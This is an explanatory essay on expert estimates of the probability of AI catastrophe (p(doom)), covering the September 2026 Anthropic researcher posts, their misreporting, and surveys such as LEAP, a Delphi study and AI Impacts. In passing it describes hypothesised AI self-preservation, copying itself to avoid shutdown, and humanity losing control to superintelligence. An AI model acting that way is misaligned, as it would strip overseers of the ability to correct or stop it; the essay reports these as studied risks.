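# Expert estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe: how they are made, why they lack a reference class, and how policy uses them

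## What the estimates say and what kind of statement they are

Many of the people who build or study artificial intelligence estimate the probability that it will end in catastrophe. They call this figure p(doom) and usually mean the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. "Catastrophe" alone can mean 50 deaths or the death of a tenth of humanity, depending on the writer, so anyone using the word needs to state the size. The term p(doom) apparently goes back to a Boston programmer in 2009, according to L'Express, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, later made it popular. Individual estimates range from near zero to near certainty. Much of the public first heard of them in September 2026.

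### The Coxon and Hubinger posts

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Samuel Marks, another team lead there, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three posts.

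There were three horizons and one number, which was Hubinger's own and not the company's, as Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* pointed out. The number was about future systems. In a follow-up post, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Hubinger called the risk from present models low. His worry was superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, arising from systems that improve themselves. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, where he put the present risk of extinction at zero, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

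Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, and the claims changed as people repeated them. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon in its headline and attached Coxon's deadline to it, although the summary below reported both men's claims correctly. The Irish Times reported that an Anthropic "whistleblower" had put the chance of everyone dying by 2030 at more than 10%, then reassured readers that the odds of humans still existing by then were almost 90%. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted Hubinger exactly but changed his deadline to 2030 a few lines later.

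Other outlets made the opposite mistake. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) attributes Hubinger's time horizon to the researcher who had quit. Novara Media's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*, puts Coxon's phrase in quotation marks together with a deadline he had not used in his post.

Attributing the 10% figure to Coxon was plainly wrong for the first few days. On 11 September he gave his own figure on TMZ's live show. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) reports it as a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years if AI companies don't get things in check. L'Express later correctly named him as the source of a 10% chance within ten years, though his resignation post, which caused the uproar, contained no figure.

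### Outcome, deadline, conditions

Moving the date from 2036 to 2030 is a bigger change than it looks. Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that the risk is the same every year. A 10% chance over ten years is then about 1% a year, and the chance by the end of 2030, a little over four years after the post, is 1 − 0.9^0.43, or about 4.4%. Run the sum the other way and a 10% chance by the end of 2030 becomes about 22% over the decade. On that assumption the misquotation more than doubles Hubinger's claim. (His real view is presumably not flat. How his ten years divide up depends on when he expects superintelligence, and his two posts gave no date for that.)

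Conditions matter as much, and reporters add and drop them just as easily. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, left out Hubinger's "more than" and added a proviso, "without proper safeguards", that his post did not contain. The two versions are different quantities. An unconditional probability is an average over the ways things might go:

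P(extinction) = P(safeguards) × P(extinction, given safeguards) + P(no safeguards) × P(extinction, given none)

If there is an even chance of proper safeguards, and a 2% risk of extinction with them, then an overall risk of 10% requires an 18% risk without them. Coxon and Hubinger both give 10% for extinction within ten years, but their figures are not equivalent, because Coxon's applies only if the companies fail to get things in check. His overall figure should be lower, unless he thinks they are certain to fail or that it makes no difference. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* includes a conditional prediction, made that week and without a number, by Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die". His remark leaves open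 how likely he thinks that condition is to be met.

The choice of outcome can change an estimate more than either of these. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an alignment researcher at a major AI lab gives a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by then. Both outcomes count as existential catastrophes, so the researcher could honestly give either figure as their p(doom).

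In Shapira's *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, the estimates from Justin Helps, a science educator and not an AI researcher, illustrate the other two variables. He puts the probability at 5% by 2040 and 70% by 2100. He gives 95% on the narrower question of whether an AI that could kill everyone would do so.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has long complained that experts make predictions too vague to hold them to. According to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, Tetlock's remedy is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans.

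### The best-known public figures

Few of the famous estimates would pass Tetlock's first step. Most reach the public through explainers such as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. TechSpot and Semafor have also reported on estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | How the words reach us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
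| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | His own post, in Axios |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | 10%, if companies don't get things in check | Human extinction | September 2036 | Interview, paraphrased by TMZ |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control away from humans | None reported | CBS interview, paraphrased by TechSpot |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Human extinction | None reported | BBC interview, quoted by Semafor |
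| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | Said to Axios itself |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | around 20% | "p(doom)" | None reported | Second-hand, in Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "p(doom)" | None reported | Second-hand, in Axios |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | no number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "p(doom)" | None reported | Quoted by Axios |

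Only the two figures from September's quarrel come with a date. Without a date, even the difference between Yampolskiy's and Hubinger's estimates is hard to judge. A steady risk of 1% a year, which is roughly Hubinger's rate, adds up to 99.99% after a little over 900 years. Yampolskiy surely means something more alarming, but his percentage alone doesn't rule out that reading.

Sources also attach the same number to different outcomes. TechSpot reports Hinton's 10–20% as the chance of AI taking control, while Axios, in its piece on the extinction debate, reports it as the chance of human extinction. The two are equivalent only if AI taking control always leads to extinction. Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes short of extinction, but Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists him at 10–25% in a table of p(doom) values. She gives a range of 10–30% for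 Musk, while Axios gives a single figure.

Hinton himself claims little for his number. "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," he told CNN, adding that such people are reporting a gut feeling. He told the BBC that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. LeCun, who takes the opposite view of the risk, also calls any figure a wild guess.

### Frequency and degree of belief

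People read probabilities in two main ways. On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of similar cases. A fair die, for instance, shows a six in about one throw out of six. Shendruk's example is the risk of dying in a plane crash, which is estimated from more than a hundred years of aviation records. "A 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036" doesn't describe anything on this reading, because the decade will happen only once and nobody can count how many decades like it ended badly.

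On the second reading, a probability is a degree of belief, or how strongly a person expects something. Philosophers and statisticians call this a subjective probability. To hold a 10% belief in extinction by 2036 is to be as confident of it as of drawing a red ball at random from a bag of ten red balls and ninety white ones. Hubinger's phrase "I personally think" shows that his number is a probability of this kind. If humanity still exists in September 2036, that will not refute him, because someone who believes a thing at 10% mostly expects it not to happen.

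Bets are the usual way to give such a belief some bite. A person who thinks rain tomorrow is 30% likely should consider $3 a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. A ticket on extinction is worthless to the winner, so this bet has to run backwards: the believer takes money now and repays it if everyone is still here at the deadline. Leaving interest aside, someone at exactly 10% should accept $90 today against a debt of $100 in 2036, since there is one chance in ten of never having to pay. (Over ten years, interest and the risk of default would swamp a gap that small, so the bet is better as a definition than as a market.)

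Degrees of belief also have to be consistent with each other. Extinction can't be more probable than existential catastrophe, which includes it, or more probable by 2036 than by 2100. This constraint is weak, since one person can satisfy it with an estimate of 0.1% and another with an estimate of 99%.

The two readings are hard to separate in practice because almost every event happens only once. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* joked that Hubinger's figure was slightly below the New York Jets' odds of reaching the 2026 playoffs. The 2026 season will also happen only once, but a forecaster can start from the Jets' many earlier seasons and adjust.

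Critics object that this record is missing. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that stating a probability implies expertise, and that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science take it for an expert estimate, even though no one has ever observed an extinction by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk calls the number "a hunch with a percent sign". The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, hold that forecasters of this risk have no special knowledge that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses and not facts, and she takes the wide spread of the figures as a sign that they carry little information about the world.

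The defense of giving numbers is that words without them are worse. Coxon's "could kill us all" is compatible with a chance of one in a million and with a chance of one in two. Hubinger's ">10%" rules out the first, and a reader who thinks the true figure is 0.1% can see that they disagree with him by a factor of at least a hundred. Still, Gold is probably right about what audiences hear. Hubinger does have inside knowledge of something narrower. In the same post, he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. That statement deserves more weight than his percentage because it is a report on his own job.

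If the number is a statement of belief, the speaker's sincerity matters in a way that it doesn't for a crash rate. Véliz suspects that for some speakers such talk is partly marketing, and Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing when Hubinger posted. Coxon's case suggests otherwise. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

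A probability alone also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A sensible person might give a 50% chance of heads both for a coin that has landed heads about half the time in a thousand tosses and for a bent coin that nobody has tossed. Ten heads in a row should hardly change the first estimate but should change the second a lot. Axios observes that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas the public hears something like Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Passengers would assume that an aircraft maker had a long record to base its estimate on, as with the first coin, but AI researchers have no such record.

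### Reference classes, tails and expected loss

A *reference class* is the set of past cases to which someone compares a new one. If a friend opens a restaurant, the class might be all the restaurants that opened in the same city over the past ten years. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that class. If 40 out of 100 of those restaurants closed within three years, the base rate of closure is 40%. The friend may argue that the right class is restaurants run by experienced cooks, which would give a different rate. Experts have no agreed reference class for AI catastrophe.

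A *point estimate* is a single number without a range. Hinton's 10–20% is a range. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a floor, so he could believe the probability is 11% or 60%. The headlines that rounded it to "10%" turned it into a point estimate.

A *tail probability* is the chance of an outcome at the extreme, very harmful end of what might happen, and extinction is the most extreme of these outcomes. Someone whose drive to work takes forty minutes on most days can predict tomorrow's drive time quite well. But they can learn almost nothing from their own trips about the chance of a fatal crash, which is a tail outcome.

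*Expected loss* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. An $800 bicycle with a 5% chance of being stolen this year has an expected loss of $40, which helps the owner judge what a better lock is worth. By the same calculation, even a small probability of extinction carries a large expected loss. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) states that he means literal extinction and estimates that mathematicians would save more than eight million lives in expectation if they could cut the risk by 0.1%. That figure is 0.1% of everyone alive, so the cut must be a tenth of a percentage point, for example from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of itself would save about 800,000. The eight million figure is the same whether the starting risk is 10% or 1%, but it depends on someone being able to tell that the risk has moved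 by a tenth of a point.

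## How surveys and forecasting panels produce the numbers

Most public estimates come from one person speaking for themselves. For firmer estimates, researchers ask many people the same written question and publish the spread of answers. When the respondents are experts and the procedure is structured, this is called expert elicitation. A written question can specify the outcome, deadline and conditions, but the answers still range widely. In one study, a group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, while in another the median for a very similar outcome was 25%. Much of the difference comes from whom the researchers asked and how they asked the question.

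### What the studies asked and found

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys, in waves, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. One question was about a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people at today's population) within five years.

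Forecasters gave estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can by then match or beat the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Under slow progress, the median expert put the probability of the catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Under rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

The Institute summarizes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve, on much smaller numbers. Each set of figures assumes its scenario, so neither is a forecast of what will happen. A reader who ignores everything between the two scenarios would put the probability by 2100 at 6% if they think the two equally likely, and at 9.2% if they are 90% sure of rapid progress.

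LEAP also asked about a far smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Superforecasters tend to give low figures for extinction, but their median for this smaller harm was the highest of the three groups.

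For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues from MIT and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons in between. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. They rated only the kinds they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as a global collapse of democracy.

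Assuming companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts' mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The mean was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. Assuming companies and governments make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, these two means fell to 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against adding these probabilities together, because they never asked for the combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe by 2030 and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If they overlapped completely, so that any catastrophe counted under all 18 headings, the chance would be 10%. The researchers also describe their figures as summaries of belief,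 not real-world frequencies. The team's summary for general readers, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is worded more loosely, stating simply that the 18 domains "carry" a probability of at least 10%.

In February 2026 the organizers of a small summit on existential risk polled the people they had invited, and 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety let them publish their answers. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

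In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) surveyed language models instead of people, asking 241 models from 33 developers a standard survey question five times at each reasoning setting. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Estimates rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but no higher.

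Kauk took the question from an older and better-known survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that survey, which was conducted in autumn 2023 and covered 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 were asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers.

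The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects in which experts and superforecasters debated each other. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offered participants money for persuading each other about nuclear, biological and AI risks. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the median superforecaster's was 1%. These estimates cover extinction from any cause, but the two groups disagreed most about AI. In spring 2023 the institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI worked with 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and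 0.12% among the skeptics.

| Study | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Result (median unless stated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2026, Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| LEAP, 2026, Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts; superforecasters; public | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62%; 70%; 35% |
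| Delphi study, 2025, Saeri and colleagues | 34 to 163 experts per risk | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion, or similar | 2030 | Mean of 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
| Poll before a summit, February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Model test, 2026, Kauk | 241 language models | Extinction or similar disempowerment by AI | None | 10% |
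| AI Impacts survey, 2023, Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment by AI | None | 5% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022, Forecasting Research Institute | Experts; superforecasters | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | 6%; 1% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023, Forecasting Research Institute | 11 worried; 11 skeptical | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20%; 0.12% |

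### Who answers

Some of these studies asked about nearly the same outcome, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the choice of respondents matters. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% and the safety leaders 25%, although the leaders' question stopped at 2100 and the researchers' had no deadline. The leaders' question also didn't say that AI had to be the cause, but most people at a gathering like that probably had AI in mind. One likely reason for the gap is that people who think the risk is negligible seldom choose to work on it.

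Visitors to a public event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the program began, higher than respondents to the AI Impacts survey, from which the question was adapted. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the self-selected audience. It also lists a change to the wording, the use of answer bins instead of free numbers, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. Nobody can say how much each factor contributed, but people who expect AI to go badly are surely more likely to attend an event about it.

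Of all these samples, the AI Impacts survey has the best claim to represent a profession. Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone from the six venues whose address they could find, about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. In principle, a response rate that low allows almost any distortion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the suspicion that the survey leaned toward alarm, and others have worried that people in AI safety were especially likely to respond.

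AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues fairly convincingly that safety enthusiasts did not drive up the median. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. We still don't know what the 85% who didn't respond would have answered, and a small number of worried respondents can raise the mean substantially.

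AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the FAQ still lists those results as "coming soon". The latest available figures, from 2023, are three years old, which is a long time in this field.

The Delphi panel is more exposed to this problem. Some members nominated themselves through a public form, and others were recruited through colleagues. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than experts in general, and that restricting experts to their own specialties may have raised the figures further. Someone who has worked on bioweapons for ten years, for example, has spent that time thinking of ways they could be used.

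Selection also explains part of the gap between experts and superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the results suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, possibly including the idea that the world will end soon. The organizers of the adversarial collaboration deliberately sought people who disagreed strongly, and they found the worried group through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community. The estimates of 20% and 0.12% therefore come from two hand-picked groups, and the difference should not be quoted as the typical gap between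 experts and forecasters.

### Outcomes, scenarios and earlier answers

Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI. This is one way the outcome in the general question could happen, so it can't be more probable. But the median for the narrow question was 10%, twice the median for the general one, and the mean was higher too. The 2022 edition of the survey had produced the same medians. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The change in wording raised the estimates, perhaps because naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to picture.

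The same survey contains a larger anomaly about timing. The researchers' combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but it didn't reach an even chance that every occupation would be automatable until 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues couldn't say for certain what caused the 69-year gap, and they count such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

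How people write the number down can matter even more. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, some respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. The same reduction would turn the AI researchers' 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

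AI Impacts doubts that the 5% is an inflated version of a figure like one in 20 million. A researcher who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who have thought hard about the subject, and have presumably considered other rare risks, give similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. AI Impacts also knows of only one observation of the effect. These are good reasons to doubt so large a distortion, but weaker reasons to doubt a smaller one, say from 1% to 5%. Grace and colleagues allow that a similar effect might apply to their respondents on some scale.

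Some surveys don't name an outcome. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that 3.4% named existential risk and another 4.0% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. Karanam presents this as a corrective to the extinction headlines, which is partly fair, but the result is compatible with the 5% median. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The answers do show that few researchers bring up extinction on their own, so when a survey asks for its probability, many will be producing a number they had never needed before.

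Two studies can also use the same word or dollar figure for different things. The Delphi study and LEAP both set a threshold of $100 billion, but LEAP's harm event requires only 50 deaths, while the Delphi study requires a million. LEAP's experts gave 62% by 2050 and even odds that the event, if it happens at all, comes by 2035, which together imply roughly 31% by 2035 for everything AI might do. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% by 2030 for just one of 24 risks. Part of the reason LEAP's probabilities aren't much higher, despite its lower death threshold, must be that the Delphi definition also counts intangible harms and slow losses, which LEAP's "event" leaves out. The rest may be due to who was on the panel or to the answer format.

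Even a carefully worded question can exclude events that readers care about. LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Most people would call that a restriction, but it didn't count because the models had already been released.

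LEAP's scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030. The Delphi study's milder scenario says only that organizations and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept it short because they feared that details such as a share of GDP would anchor the answers. They accept that, as a result, one expert may have pictured a few voluntary audits and another an international treaty. The fall from 21.5% to 12% is therefore hard to translate into the effect of any actual policy.

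Finally, respondents may have seen other people's answers. In the second and third rounds of the Delphi study, experts saw histograms of the panel's earlier ratings, with their own previous answers already filled in. This was meant to let them learn from each other's reasons and correct misunderstandings, and anonymity removes the pressure to agree with someone famous. But histograms also show everyone where the middle of the panel is, and prefilled answers make it easy to change nothing. Agreement after three rounds is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had never seen each other's figures.

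Kauk's language models are the extreme case, because published surveys are probably in their training data. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the outputs are unlikely to be independent judgments and may convey a consensus that humans don't have. The researchers who answered the same question in 2023 were far more divided, with the middle 90% of their answers running from 0% to 70%. Treating the 241 models as additional respondents would count those researchers twice.

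### The pull of an even split

The probability that people give to an outcome depends on how the questioner has divided up the possibilities, because people start near an even split across the options and don't adjust far enough. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*. For example, someone who knows nothing about horses would naturally give each runner in a five-horse race a 20% chance of winning. If the questionnaire lists only "the grey horse" and "any other horse", the same person will move toward 50% for the grey.

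The Delphi experts had five levels of harm to choose from: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An even split gives catastrophe 20%, and the panel's two highest means were 21.5% and 21.0%. That looks suspicious, so it is worth working through. A simple model treats the stated probability as a mixture of the even split and what the expert really believes:

stated probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × believed probability

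Here n is the number of options, and w is the strength of the pull, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the expert splits the probability evenly among the options). With five options, 1/n is 20%.

With a moderate pull of w = 0.25, an expert who believes that catastrophe is impossible will still give it 5 points, and one who believes its probability is 5% will give it 8.75. With w = 0.5, the expert who thinks it impossible will give it 10. The study's two most quoted findings are that all 24 risks stay above 5% even with mitigations, and that 18 of them reach 10% without. At both thresholds, the design of the answer sheet could account for much of the reported probability.

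The highest figures are different, because in this model the pull toward 20% can't lift an answer above 20%. Unless w is close to 1, a stated 21.5% means the experts believe the probability is at least that high. The panel also put more points on the worse levels than an even split would. Its mean severity for dangerous capabilities was 3.49 on the five-point scale, compared with 3 for an even split. Without the points on "catastrophic", the mean was about 3.1, compared with 2.5 for an even split over the four lower levels.

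The comparisons between risks should also hold up. Every risk had the same five options, so the pull can't explain why dangerous capabilities scored 21.5% and false information 12.8%, or why mitigations brought competition between AI developers down from about 17% to 7%. If anything, it would shrink such differences. Under this model, if w is 0.25 throughout, a real gap of 12 points would appear as 9. This makes the ranking more trustworthy than the levels, which suits the study's stated aim of setting priorities, although the headlines reported the levels.

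Because all the experts used the same scale, their answers don't show how much its layout influenced them. A future panel could test this by giving half its members a scale that splits "catastrophic" in two, for instance at 100 million deaths. The split doesn't change the risk itself, so both halves should give the same total probability for everything above a million deaths. If the total is higher on the longer scale, the difference shows the size of the layout's effect.

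The AI Impacts survey happens to contain something close to such a comparison. Besides being asked directly about extinction, respondents divided 100% among several long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. A direct question in effect has two options, so an even split would be 50%. With more options the even share is smaller, so partition dependence should lower the answer. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, against means of 14.4% to 19.4% for the three direct questions. This difference is suggestive, especially because the question with several outcomes had respondents assume that human-level AI will exist, which should have raised the figure. But the wordings also differ in other ways, and the median was 5% for that question and for two of the three direct ones, so any pull toward an even split acted mostly on a minority with high answers.

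### Why so few people changed their minds

The adversarial collaboration brought the two groups together to discuss one agreed question, and their disagreement hardly shrank, which suggests that it was not only about wording and samples. Over eight weeks, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that even these changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard.

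The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so lack of effort doesn't explain their disagreement. Working conditions may have contributed in the 2022 tournament. Participants who commented on the results complained of slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates, feedback that took more than a week to arrive, and team identities that made people stubborn. The 2023 project added video calls and more time, but the outcome was much the same.

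Another possibility is that the skeptics in the field at large don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goal is. 63% had at most heard of it, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. The less familiar people were with such ideas, the less worried they tended to be. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

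Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. And about one respondent in eleven worked in AI safety, where people are bound to be both familiar with the ideas and concerned about the risk.

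Field also had respondents read one of four short texts, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one ordinary news article for comparison, and rate the same statements before and after. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the reading had any effect. The test was weak, since the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people got that far. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration are better evidence that ignorance can't explain every dismissal of the risk, though it may explain some. They spent weeks on the material and could explain the case for worry accurately, but their estimates stayed near one in a thousand.

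The 2023 participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds, and wanted ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, and a negative result would reassure the other side. But participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. The Institute points out that small numbers are logical here, because if a single question could be expected to remove most of the disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

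Much of the dispute was about timing. The skeptics saw a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Forecasts that stop at 2100 therefore cover most of the danger the worried group sees, but not most of what the skeptics see. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including large falls in population or well-being, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics.

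Optimists and pessimists among LEAP's forecasters agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting.

In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high probabilities of catastrophe from AI also tended to give high probabilities for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which suggests that part of the disagreement about AI comes from a general sense of how fragile the world is. Social ties also seem to matter, since one of the most informative cruxes for both groups in 2023 was whether their own peers would change their minds.

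The worried participants were also willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments say much about the future. This difference may come partly from the positions themselves, because someone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, while someone who expects more of the same can point to the record. But both groups drew on the past. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The worried participants started from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans spread across the continents and many of the large mammals died out.

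## Why there is no agreed reference class for AI catastrophe

The skeptics and the worried participants both argued from history, but they chose different reference classes. That choice strongly affected their estimates, and neither group could show that the other had chosen wrongly. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

### One event, many classes

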